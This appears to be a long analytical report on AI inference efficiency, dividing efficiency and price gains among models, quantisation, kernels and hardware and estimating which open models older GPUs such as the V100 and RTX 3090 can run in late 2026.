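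Intelligence per watt rose by a factor of 5.3 in two years, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to models and 1.7 to accelerators. The factor of 3.1 equals the ratio of the success rates, 71.3 to 23.2. Dividing each success rate by its intelligence per watt gives a power draw of about 293 watts for the 2023 model and accelerator and 171 for the 2025 ones, a ratio of 1.7. So they count all of the rise in success as progress in models and all of the fall in power as progress in hardware. A controlled test would run both models on both accelerators.

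Hardware may have contributed to the model factor. GPT-OSS-120B needs more than 60 GB even at four bits, so it could not have run on the 24 GB Turing card. The 2023 baseline may also be too low. The paper's table lists it as Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1, the name of the version without instruction training, whereas the 2024 model is explicitly instruction-trained. If the baseline was that version, some of the improvement comes from instruction training.

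The first problem is small. Qwen3-32B takes up about 17 GB at four bits, so it fits on the Turing card, and it succeeded on 69.5% of the questions in the same study. In separate tests, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that going from 16 bits to four lowered scores by about five percentage points. With a loss of that size, Qwen3-32B could still answer about 2.8 times as many questions on the old card as Mixtral did. Most of the factor of 3.1 is therefore available without a new accelerator.

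### Why the unit changes the ranking

Power is the rate at which a chip uses energy, so intelligence per watt ignores how long an answer takes. If two chips each draw 200 watts and one finishes in half the time, they get the same score per watt, but the faster one uses half the energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also divide the success rate by the energy per question in joules. By this measure, efficiency rose by a factor of 18, with a factor of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from accelerators. On a log scale, models account for 39% of the gain per joule, compared with 68% of the gain per watt. The two splits may cover different periods, since the per-watt split spans 2023 to 2025 and the caption for the per-joule split gives 16 months.

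The higher hardware figure per joule may include gains from models. A mixture of experts finishes sooner than a dense model of the same size on any chip. If the split again credits models only with the rise in success, this saving counts as a hardware gain. The paper's online summary leaves for future work the separation of architecture, training and distillation on the model side from kernels and quantisation on the accelerator side.

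Measuring per joule rather than per watt also matters to someone who keeps the same card. Qwen3-32B is a dense model, so at four bits the Turing card must read about 17 GB per token, compared with about 6.7 GB for the active part of Mixtral. If both models ran at the limit set by memory bandwidth and wrote equally long answers, Qwen3-32B would take 2.5 times as long. The 2.8-fold gain per watt would shrink to about 1.1-fold per joule, and long reasoning could turn it into a loss.

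Batching is an even clearer example. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues raised the batch size on a B200 from 1 to 64, Qwen3-8B's energy per question fell from 6,449 joules to 548, while power rose from 255 watts to 883. A runtime can therefore cut energy per answer more than tenfold on the same chip, but the higher power would lower its score per watt.

Production figures have the same attribution problem. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the energy for a median text prompt in Google's Gemini app fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to model improvements and 1.4 to better use of machines, which would make model improvements responsible for about 90% of the reduction on a log scale. But Google did not hold the hardware or the models' ability constant. It also calculated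 the median by ranking its models by energy per prompt and taking the figure for the model that served the middle prompt, so moving enough users to a smaller model could lower the median abruptly.

### A worked example on one V100

The table shows how the gains combine on one old card, the 32 GB V100. Suppose its owner wanted to run Llama 3.1 70B, a leading open model of 2024, and later switched to models from 2026. Each speed is the highest that memory bandwidth allows for one user with a short context. Speeds for models that don't fit are calculated as if the card had enough memory.

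| Model and precision | Weights (GB) | Fits | Read per token (GB) | Decode ceiling (tokens per second) | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, 16 bits | 140 | No | 140 | 6 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 4 bits | 36 | No | 36 | 25 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 4 bits | 14 | Yes | 14 | 65 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 4 bits | 18 | Yes | 1.5 | 580 | 9.0 |

The ceiling rises by a factor of about 90. On a log scale, quantisation accounts for 30% of the increase, the smaller dense model for 21% and the mixture of experts for 49%.

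These shares don't reflect the most important change, which is that the card couldn't run a capable model before and now can. Even with four-bit weights, the 70-billion-parameter model is about 4 GB too large for the card. The newer dense model at 16 bits needs 54 GB, so it doesn't fit either. The owner needs both quantisation and a better-trained smaller model, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

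The owner could also run the Llama model at three bits. It would then take up about 27 GB, leave room for up to 14,000 tokens of context, and generate at most 33 tokens per second, with some loss of accuracy. Two V100s could hold the four-bit version. Either option might be worthwhile for questions about obscure facts, because Li's results suggest that Meta's 70-billion-parameter models would answer about 62% of the test questions, compared with 47% for a typical 27-billion-parameter model. The example therefore assumes that the owner cares mostly about reasoning and everyday tasks.

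### The argument from a fixed ceiling

The example suggests a general argument for compression and better training over better kernels. For a single user with a short context, decode speed is roughly

tokens per second = u × memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per weight)

where u is the fraction of the ceiling that the software reaches. A better kernel can only raise u, which can't exceed 1. Quantisation reduces the bytes per weight, while better training and sparse architectures reduce the active parameters needed for a given ability. Those changes raise the ceiling itself, and they multiply.

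Good software already runs fairly close to the hardware's peak speed. In tests with Qwen3-32B on the H200, a Hopper card, *Analytical Power-Aware Provisioning for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated AI Inference* (2026) fitted its model of serving speed with 77% of peak bandwidth and 67% of peak arithmetic speed. At those rates, even perfect kernels would make memory-bound work only 1.3 times as fast and arithmetic-bound work only 1.5 times as fast.

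The A5000 results support the argument about small batches. The card has a rated bandwidth of 768 GB/s, so with eight users and 16-bit weights it can generate at most about 384 tokens per second. In Han and Qu's controlled test with 128-token answers, Transformers reached 65% of that ceiling and vLLM reached 80%. Four-bit weights raised the ceiling to about 1,000 tokens per second, and vLLM with Marlin reached 74% of that. Going from Transformers with 16-bit weights to vLLM with Marlin increased speed by a factor of 2.97. The higher ceiling contributed a factor of 2.6 and running closer to the ceiling contributed 1.14, or 88% and 12% of the gain on a log scale.

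Better kernels may help less on cards with slow memory. Waseem and Hassan measured 9.6 milliseconds per token for a seven-billion-parameter model on an H100, although reading the weights should take only 3.7. Compiling the model into fewer, larger kernels cut the time to 5.7 milliseconds. On the A10G, which has slower memory, decoding was already much closer to the minimum time needed to read the weights, because each read took long enough to hide most of the delays.

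Dividing the size of the four-bit weights by the card's rated bandwidth gives the minimum time per token without speculative decoding. If that is longer than the time available, no faster kernel can meet the target. The 27-billion-parameter model needs at least 15 milliseconds per token on a V100, so someone who wants 100 tokens per second (10 milliseconds per token) without speculative decoding has to choose a different model.

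However, the gains from quantisation are limited too. Going from 16 bits to four gives a one-time fourfold speedup, and going to two bits can at most double the speed again, usually with a clear loss of accuracy. Success rates can't compound for long either. A model with a 71% success rate can improve by a factor of at most 1.4 on the same questions, although harder questions would leave more room. Over the long run, the argument supports better training and architecture more than it supports compression in general.

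### Where the argument fails

The first problem is that when a model reads fewer bytes, fixed delays take up a larger share of each step. *Analytical Power-Aware Provisioning for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated AI Inference* puts the delay at 1 millisecond per step on the H200. On an old card with less suitable software, it may be several milliseconds. The table shows the two newer models on the V100 with such delays added.

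| Fixed delay per token | Dense 27B (tokens per second) | MoE 35B-A3B (tokens per second) | Advantage of the MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 580 | 9.0 |
| 1 millisecond | 61 | 367 | 6.0 |
| 5 milliseconds | 49 | 149 | 3.0 |

With a delay of 5 milliseconds, the mixture of experts runs at only about a quarter of its maximum speed. Better kernels and CUDA graphs could then make it almost four times as fast, but the dense model only about 1.3 times as fast, so compression increases the potential gain from kernel development.

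Prefill has a different speed limit, which four-bit weights don't raise. Waseem and Hassan found that the same weight-only quantisation could speed up decode and slow down prefill within a single request. A V100 would need at least 4.5 seconds to process a 4,000-token prompt with the 70-billion-parameter model, whether its weights had 16 bits or four. The two newer models would need at least 1.7 and 0.2 seconds because they have fewer active parameters. Kernels also matter more in prefill, and SparkAttention's 1.80× speedup on the V100 came from processing many tokens at once.

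The argument is even weaker for large batches, because a runtime that shares each read of the weights among many requests raises the ceiling rather than just getting closer to it. This is why the runtime's contribution overtook quantisation's in Han and Qu's tests as the number of users grew.

Finally, a model may use only a small part of an old card's capacity. The slow four-bit model in Licardo and Tanković's test used at most about 5% of the T4's bandwidth, so a better kernel could have helped far more than removing further bits. Waseem and Hassan found that methods that replace kernels, among which they count quantisation, gave a speed-up on one platform and a slowdown on another in 6 of 21 comparisons. This happened in none of the 14 comparisons for methods that remove work, such as dropping tokens. The software versions and host computers also differed, so the chips may not explain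 every reversal. Still, a speed-up from four-bit weights on a new card is weak evidence of one on an old card until someone has tested the kernel there.

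## How fast the price of a given capability has fallen

Market prices cover many more models and longer periods than tests on a single card, but they mix gains from new chips and stronger competition with those from better software and models. For open models, the lowest cost of reaching a given score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Newer chips account for a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.5. That leaves a factor of 3 to 3.5 a year, only some of which can benefit an old card. The uncertainty is large, and the result depends heavily on which models are in the sample.

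### Following the cheapest model at a fixed score

Researchers choose a benchmark score and record each model that reaches it at a lower price than any earlier model. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of these record-low prices, and the slope gives the factor by which the price falls each year. Epoch AI's Ben Cottier and colleagues did this for six benchmarks in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). The table shows the record-low prices they found for matching the original GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond. Each price is an average of the input and output token prices, with input weighted three times as heavily.

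| Date | Model | Score (%) | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36 | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39 | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53 | $0.12 |

The price fell about 312-fold in 21 months. That is 27-fold a year based on the first and last prices alone, or 40-fold a year based on the fitted line. On a log scale, two-thirds of the fall came in the eleven weeks between Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a different start date could change the yearly rate a lot. The last model in the table, Microsoft's Phi 4, has 14 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, it takes about 7 GB and fits on every card covered here.

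### Why the price per token misleads

The bill for a task depends on the number of tokens as well as their price:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

A reasoning model can generate many times as many tokens as another model to answer the same question, so it can cost more even at a lower price per token. Cottier and colleagues therefore left reasoning models out of their comparison.

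The cost of a task can also fall while the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold but the cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months corresponds to about fivefold a year, but this is a single pair of closed models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the change came from hardware or profit margins.

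Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, also count the cost of failed attempts:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability of a correct answer

If an attempt costs $0.02 and succeeds 20% of the time, a correct answer costs $0.10 on average. This assumes that attempts are independent and that the user can recognise a correct answer. For each problem, Erol and colleagues took the cheapest option among ten models and a human expert, then tracked the average cost across problems from May 2024 to February 2025. *The Price of Progress* converts their results into price falls of 24.5-fold per year on MATH-500 and 3.2-fold per year on AIME 2024. The human expert probably explains part of the gap, because the expert's fee stays in the average for any problem that no model can solve, and AIME has more of these problems.

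Erol and colleagues also removed each type of model from the comparison to see how much the lowest cost would rise. Cheap small models mattered most for basic arithmetic, large models for knowledge questions, and reasoning models for difficult mathematics. Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer, or asking it to revise its answer, rarely justified the extra cost. The researchers conclude that new models, rather than these techniques, caused most of the fall in cost.

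### The cost of a whole benchmark run

In *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT tried to separate the causes in more detail. They recovered price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each model, they multiplied the lowest price from any provider by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark. If a model's price changed, they counted the new price as another data point. GPQA-Diamond had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models.

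They then fitted this equation separately to each benchmark:

ln(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × ln[score ÷ (1 − score)] + β₂ × years

The middle term adjusts for the score and stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The last coefficient, β₂, measures how the cost changes each year for models with the same score. The cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year, so a β₂ of −1.53 means a 4.6-fold yearly drop.

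The main results cover only the Pareto frontier, which excludes any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one. The table compares these results with those for all models. It covers GPQA-Diamond, a set of mock AIME problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs. Brackets show 90% intervals.

| Benchmark and sample | Data points | Yearly reduction factor | After the published hardware correction |
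|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, frontier | 53 | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 3.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, open frontier | 35 | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| GPQA-Diamond, all models | 135 | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 2.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond, all open models | 72 | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) | 0.85 (0.4–1.7) |
| AIME, frontier | 42 | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 8.2 |
| AIME, open frontier | 30 | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| AIME, all open models | 55 | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) | 1.9 (1.0–3.6) |
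| SWE-bench Verified, frontier | 13 | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | 3.3 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the frontier results as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The evidence for software engineering is very weak, because its interval includes no fall. They also left out price rises, which they attribute mostly to cheap providers dropping old models. Leaving these out is defensible, but it tends to make prices appear to fall faster.

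### Using open models to remove the effect of competition

A lower price can mean a smaller profit rather than a lower running cost. The only company offering a model can charge far more than the model costs to run, then cut the price when a rival appears. Anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its lowest price close to the cost of the GPUs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore use open models to estimate technical progress, and attribute the remaining difference from closed models to competition.

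Dividing the frontier factor for all models by the factor for open models gives a rough competition factor of 1.15 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 2.5 on AIME. The intervals are too wide to establish either number. In one episode, prices dropped suddenly for closed models that scored between 40% and 60% on GPQA-Diamond but not for open models in the same range, which supports the idea that competition has lowered prices.

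The method works only if profit margins on open models stay roughly constant. If more companies began hosting them and competed harder, part of the 4.6-fold fall came from shrinking margins. Growing demand could also have lowered prices, since a busier provider can run larger batches. Larger batches do reduce the provider's costs, but they require no new technique, and someone who uses a card alone doesn't get that saving.

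### Is the hardware correction right?

Gundlach and colleagues write that they divide the price trend by the yearly gain in hardware, but in their tables they multiply it by 0.7 (4.602 × 0.7 = 3.221). Multiplying by 0.7 would be correct if hardware of a given performance became 30% cheaper each year.

Their source, Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, instead estimates how much more performance a dollar buys. Epoch AI's announcement of its hardware database likewise describes leading chips as "30% more cost-effective with each passing year". If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much performance, the cost of a given performance falls by 1 − 1 ÷ 1.3, or 23%. The source therefore supports dividing by 1.3, which raises the result for open models on GPQA-Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5, with an interval of 1.7 to 7.4.

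The size of the hardware gain is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Rahman's figure uses launch prices, which include a share of the server and an adjustment for inflation, according to Epoch AI's notes on the method. The newer estimate of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, uses the chips that customers bought from 2023 to 2025. Dividing the annual fall in price by 1.49 leaves a factor of 3.1. Epoch AI also found almost no hardware gain until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Most of the price data come from this second period, so if providers' costs had followed new chips immediately, the remaining factor would be only 2.3. That is probably too low, because providers also keep using chips they bought earlier.

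The price fall that remains after correcting for hardware and competition, whatever its exact size, combines the effects of distillation, better training data, mixtures of experts, quantisation, kernels and serving software. It also includes any error in those corrections, so it does not measure the effect of any one technique.

### Typical models and different levels of ability

The result for open models depends strongly on the frontier sample. With all open models included, the adjusted factor for GPQA-Diamond is 0.85, where a factor below 1 means the cost rose. The interval is 0.4 to 1.7, so the data are compatible with no technical progress among typical open models. Dividing by 1.3 instead of multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.93 and the same conclusion.

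Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers have other goals, such as speed or abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. That seems reasonable, but selection probably contributes too. A new model joins the frontier only if it is better or cheaper than earlier ones, so the best bargain would improve as more models came out, even if they varied randomly around an unchanged average. The frontier therefore tracks a buyer's best option, which improves faster than the typical model. The owner of an old card can also choose the best option, so the frontier is the more relevant measure, as long as the model fits on the card.

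The rate also varies with ability, which a single factor of 3 or 3.5 does not show. Among models in the highest GPQA-Diamond score band, the price fell 31-fold a year, but in the lowest band it fell only 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixtures of experts may have helped the more capable models most. The starting point probably also matters, because the first model to reach a high score is usually large and expensive, while the weakest models were already small and cheap in 2024.

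In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoided the hardware correction by using mid-2025 prices for old and new models alike, so providers were running all the models on hardware available at the same time. They compared open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The price of the cheapest open models at a given level of performance fell about 12 times a year. A regression on a broader sample gave a fall of only 3 to 4 times a year, so here too the choice of sample changed the estimate by a factor of about three.

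Gundlach and colleagues also divided the trend into a fall in the active parameters needed for a given score and a fall in the cost per parameter. The cost per parameter fell relatively slowly for the more capable models, which suggests that smaller and sparser models contributed more than better kernels and serving software, although the analysis doesn't give a precise split.

### Prices in 2026

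Price data from 2026 show that most of the fall comes from new models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with an ability score estimated from 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given ability fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7. Other ways of handling errors in the ability score give factors from 1.4 to 2.4. When Zhu followed the same models from month to month, their prices fell by only 7% a year.

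Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although the interval is wide enough to allow a modest fall or a larger rise. Zhu also could not establish a decline in the price per completed task. For that test, Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to all earlier months.

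*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a faster decline of 71% a year, or a factor of about 3.4, from February 2024 to October 2026. It weights models by usage and adjusts for speed and context length as well as ability. The prices of existing models again changed little. Without weighting, they fell by 14% a year. With weighting, they rose by 11% a year because the low introductory prices of two popular models ended.

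The stable posted prices of existing models are weak evidence that better kernels and serving software would do little on an old card. Better software should make an existing model cheaper to run, but a provider can keep that saving as profit or pass it on only in the price of its next model. NVIDIA reports a fivefold gain from software for GPT-OSS-120B, which shows that a model's running cost can fall a lot after its release.

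A third estimate is much higher. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI estimate that the price has fallen 13-fold a year. Zhu cites the same rate from a study by Emberson and Roodman, who tracked the cost of completing tasks since 2023 and compared models, reasoning settings and token limits.

### Why the estimates disagree

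| Source | Period | What it follows | Yearly reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | 2021 to early 2025 | Lowest price per token at a fixed score | 9 to 900, median 50 |
| Erol and colleagues | May 2024 to February 2025 | Lowest expected cost of a correct answer | 3.2 on AIME, 24.5 on MATH-500 |
| *The Price of Progress* | April 2024 to November 2025 | Lowest cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | 5.3 on GPQA-Diamond, 11.7 on AIME |
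| Roodman and Bye | Since 2023 | Cost of completing a task | 13 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | February 2024 to October 2026 | Price per token across the market, weighted by use | 3.4 |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Price per token across the market, unweighted | 1.4 to 2.4 |

All of these price declines include the effects of hardware and competition. The fastest rates are based on few data points. The rate of 900-fold a year, for matching GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond, is fitted to only four prices over seven months, falling from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. Such a rate describes a sudden drop and can't continue for long. Epoch AI now considers that dataset less than ideal because it leaves out reasoning models and is unusually vulnerable to models tuned for the benchmarks. Epoch instead uses a rough figure of 5 to 10 times a year.

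The lowest estimates average over a market that includes many models that are expensive for their ability. That can't fully explain why the estimates are low, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models above two fixed levels of ability and found that prices fell by factors of only 1.6 and 2.3 a year. The choice of ability level may matter more, since cheap models had already reached the lower level by January 2025, which left less room for the price to fall. Prices per token also don't reflect the saving when a newer model needs fewer tokens for the same task.

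The Densing Law implies that smaller models alone would cut prices 11- to 14-fold a year, but none of these figures confirms this. Gundlach and colleagues also compare their threefold yearly rate with the factor of 3.1 in *Intelligence per Watt*, but that factor covers the whole period from 2023 to 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates of progress without hardware gains:

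| Estimate | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Price of open models at a fixed GPQA-Diamond score | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Computation for training a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7 | 1/6 |
| The part of training progress that also helps small training runs | 1.1 | 1/6 |
| Computation for training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy | 2.5 | 1/6 |

Their weighted geometric mean is 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gives the first estimate half the weight because it is the only one that concerns the cost of running a model. Using 3.5 for that estimate would raise the mean only to 2.6. The third estimate is low because most of the training innovations it covers save more as training runs get larger. Averaging is a reasonable way to rely less on a small sample of prices, but the result isn't an independent measurement of inference efficiency.

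Tadepalli also cites an estimate that developers can cut the computation for inference about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much computation for training. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore comes from developers spending more on training. This makes no difference to the owner of an old card, because the developer pays for the training and the owner gets a smaller model.

### Two years of progress on a card already owned

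The table compounds the 4.6-fold yearly fall for open models over two years, using either estimate of the hardware gain.

| Hardware gain per year | Hardware factor over two years | Algorithmic factor over two years | Total | Algorithmic share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 12.5 | 21 | 83% |
| 49% | 2.2 | 9.5 | 21 | 74% |

Someone who rents the newest hardware can get the full 21-fold reduction, while someone who uses a card bought before the two years began can get at most the algorithmic part. With the first row's figures, a set of questions that took the card ten hours would take it 48 minutes with a newer model and software. The 90% interval for the yearly factor gives a range from 11 minutes to three and a half hours. With Tadepalli's average of 2.5-fold a year, the questions would take about an hour and a half.

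Older cards don't get even the full algorithmic gain, because some new models don't fit in their memory and some new kernels don't support them. Some of the gain attributed to algorithms may also come from newer hardware. Epoch AI measures a chip's performance as operations per second times the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in FP16 scores the same in both formats. If a provider doubles its speed by switching to FP8, the speedup therefore counts as algorithmic progress, even though a V100 or T4 can't do FP8 arithmetic.

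Peak arithmetic is also a poor guide to how fast a chip runs models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so agent capacity per unit of computing capacity rose about 1.8-fold. If this ratio had risen as fast in 2024 and 2025, entirely because of the chips, the yearly algorithmic factor would fall from 3.1 to about 1.7. This is an extreme case, since better software may have contributed and the periods differ, but it means that 9.5 or 12.5 is closer to an upper estimate for an old card than to a typical one.

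### The best models cost more to run each year

While a given ability gets cheaper, the cost of running the best model has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*. Each estimate is based on only five to seven record-setting models, but the direction is plausible because the best models have become larger and reason for longer. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the best result still costs ten times more. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it tested its o3 model on ARC-AGI puzzles.

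Some progress on benchmarks comes from higher spending. At the observed rate, a frontier score of 50% on GPQA-Diamond would rise to about 79% in a year, but only to about 66% if cost were held constant. Gundlach and colleagues found that models below a fixed cost had almost stopped improving on this benchmark by late 2025. In mathematics, holding cost constant slowed progress by only about 15%, and a model that cost $0.10 to test did about as well on AIME as one from three months earlier that cost $1.00. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning improved performance in mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of inference.

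An old card has a fixed amount of computing power, so it can't benefit when the best models improve by using more. It can still benefit when smaller models become able to do the same work, as happened in mathematics. Even the results at constant cost somewhat overstate the gains for an old card, because the same money buys more computation each year on new hardware.

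## What older cards can run now, and at what cost in energy and money

A 24 GB card from 2020 can now run open models that score about as well as the best closed models of a year earlier. For a single user, an old card can match a newer one on cost and sometimes on energy, but a new card that serves many people at once uses far less energy per token.

### How far one card trails the frontier

Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one top gaming card with the best models of any kind. It fitted a straight line to the leading scores in each group and measured the gap between the lines in months. The open models lagged by 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro and 7.4 on GPQA-Diamond. The lag was 12.4 months on LM Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers. The data end in August 2025.

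To decide which models fit on a card, Epoch AI allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for four-bit weights, 6.6 GiB for the KV cache and 2 GiB for the runtime. It set the limit at 28 billion parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090. The RTX 3090 has as much memory as the 4090, and the larger V100 has as much as the 5090, so the older cards can hold the same models but run them more slowly.

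The table uses Epoch AI's scores on GPQA-Diamond to show what a 24 GB card could run at different dates. The last model slightly exceeds the 28-billion-parameter limit, but its weights take up only about 17 GB at four bits.

| Date | Model for a 24 GB card | Score (%) | Best closed model by then | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Mistral 7B | 18 | Claude 2 | 35 |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 36 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54 |
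| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 57.5 | o1 | 75 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 71 | Grok 4 | 87 |

Mistral 7B scored below the 25% expected from guessing on these four-option questions. Scores on the same card rose 53 points in 21 months, but the best closed model stayed 16 to 18 points ahead. The LM Arena gap between Vicuna-13B, a popular open model of 2023, and the Qwen3 model in the table implies that people would prefer the Qwen3 model's answer about 80% of the time.

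Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with that warning, although it measures what users like as well as what a model can do. Small models were also catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the frontier.

Between January and late May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models of any size lagged the leading models by an average of four months. It compared them using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which no leading model was significantly better. Requiring the open model to have a strictly higher score raised the lag to six months. These figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers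 don't release all their best models. Hugging Face estimated the lag at two to five months in autumn 2026, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page.

The four-month figure is a poor guide to what a single old card can run, because GLM-5.2, a leading open model of 2026, has 744 billion parameters and would take up at least 370 GB at four bits. A better guide is the hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is also in Epoch AI's data. It came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025 (142.0) and o3 of April 2025 (147.3), which puts it 10 to 12 months behind the frontier. Its score has a margin of error of several points, but the result agrees with the longer end of the earlier range.

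### Which models fit in late 2026

Epoch AI's formula would limit a 16 GB card to about 12 billion parameters, which is too low for recent models. The formula reserves more than 800 kB of cache per token, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs about 20 kB. The table shows how the limits change with a 1 GiB cache.

| Memory | Older cards | Limit with Epoch AI's cache (billions of parameters) | Limit with a 1 GiB cache | Strong option in late 2026 |
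|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | T4, smaller V100 | 12 | 24 | Qwen4-35B-A3B at about three bits |
| 24 GB | P40, RTX 3090 | 27 | 38 | Qwen4-35B-A3B at four bits |
| 32 GB | Larger V100 | 40 | 53 | Qwen4-35B-A3B at four to six bits |

Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on December 4, 2026. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives the model's score on the current Artificial Analysis index as 25 at the highest reasoning setting, the best result of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. Qwen3.8-27B, the dense model that many owners of 24 GB cards used before, scored 20, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28. Artificial Analysis has made its index much harder since 2025, when GPT-5 scored 69, so scores from 2025 and 2026 can't be compared. A 32 GB card can't run a better model than a 24 GB card can, but it has room for longer contexts or more precise weights.

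The model's name doesn't reflect its full size. *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card* (Hermes, 2026) describes a table of about 20.5 billion extra parameters, which stores information about short sequences of tokens. With the table, the model has about 56 billion parameters and would take up about 30 GB at four bits. But the model reads only 16 rows of the table for each token, so the table can probably stay in main memory with little loss of speed. The remaining 35 billion parameters take up about 19 GB.

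Hermes also relays reports from users who got more than 100 tokens per second at four bits on AMD's RX 7900 XTX, a 24 GB gaming card from 2022. These reports are second-hand, and the blog's author is an AI agent, but the speed is plausible. The card's bandwidth is 960 GB/s and the model uses about 3.8 billion parameters per token, so the ceiling is about 470 tokens per second. A speed of 100 tokens per second is about a fifth of the ceiling, the same fraction that oMLX measured for an earlier version of the model on an Apple chip.

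The RTX 3090 and V100 have nearly the same bandwidth as the AMD card, so 100 tokens per second is a reasonable guess for them if their kernels are equally good. Pascal cards will probably be much slower, since Kang got only 17 to 20 tokens per second from them with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The new model works in llama.cpp, which still runs on all these generations. But a quarter of the model's layers use a new form of attention that reads only a few thousand selected tokens from the context, and a general kernel for an old card may not save as much time as this design allows.

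Much larger models can also run if the computer has enough main memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes a test in which Axel Labs ran a model with 748 billion parameters on one RTX 4090. Such a system depends much more on its main memory, which must hold hundreds of gigabytes, than on the card.

### Long agent tasks are harder

An agent reads files, calls other programs and checks the results, so it uses far more tokens than a chatbot does. Epoch AI estimates that the average length of a reasoning model's answers grows fivefold a year and can reach 20,000 tokens. At that length, the cache would take up 15 GiB by Epoch's formula, and the largest model that fits on a 24 GB card would shrink from 27 billion parameters to about 11 billion. Hybrid models avoid most of this problem because their cache takes up 20 kB per token, or 0.4 GB for 20,000 tokens.

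Older cards still take longer. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens during a task, a card that generates 100 tokens per second needs 33 minutes. oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) gives about 330 tokens per second for the same model on an H200, which would need 10 minutes. The V100 would also need at least a minute to read a million tokens of files and results, and in practice several times as long.

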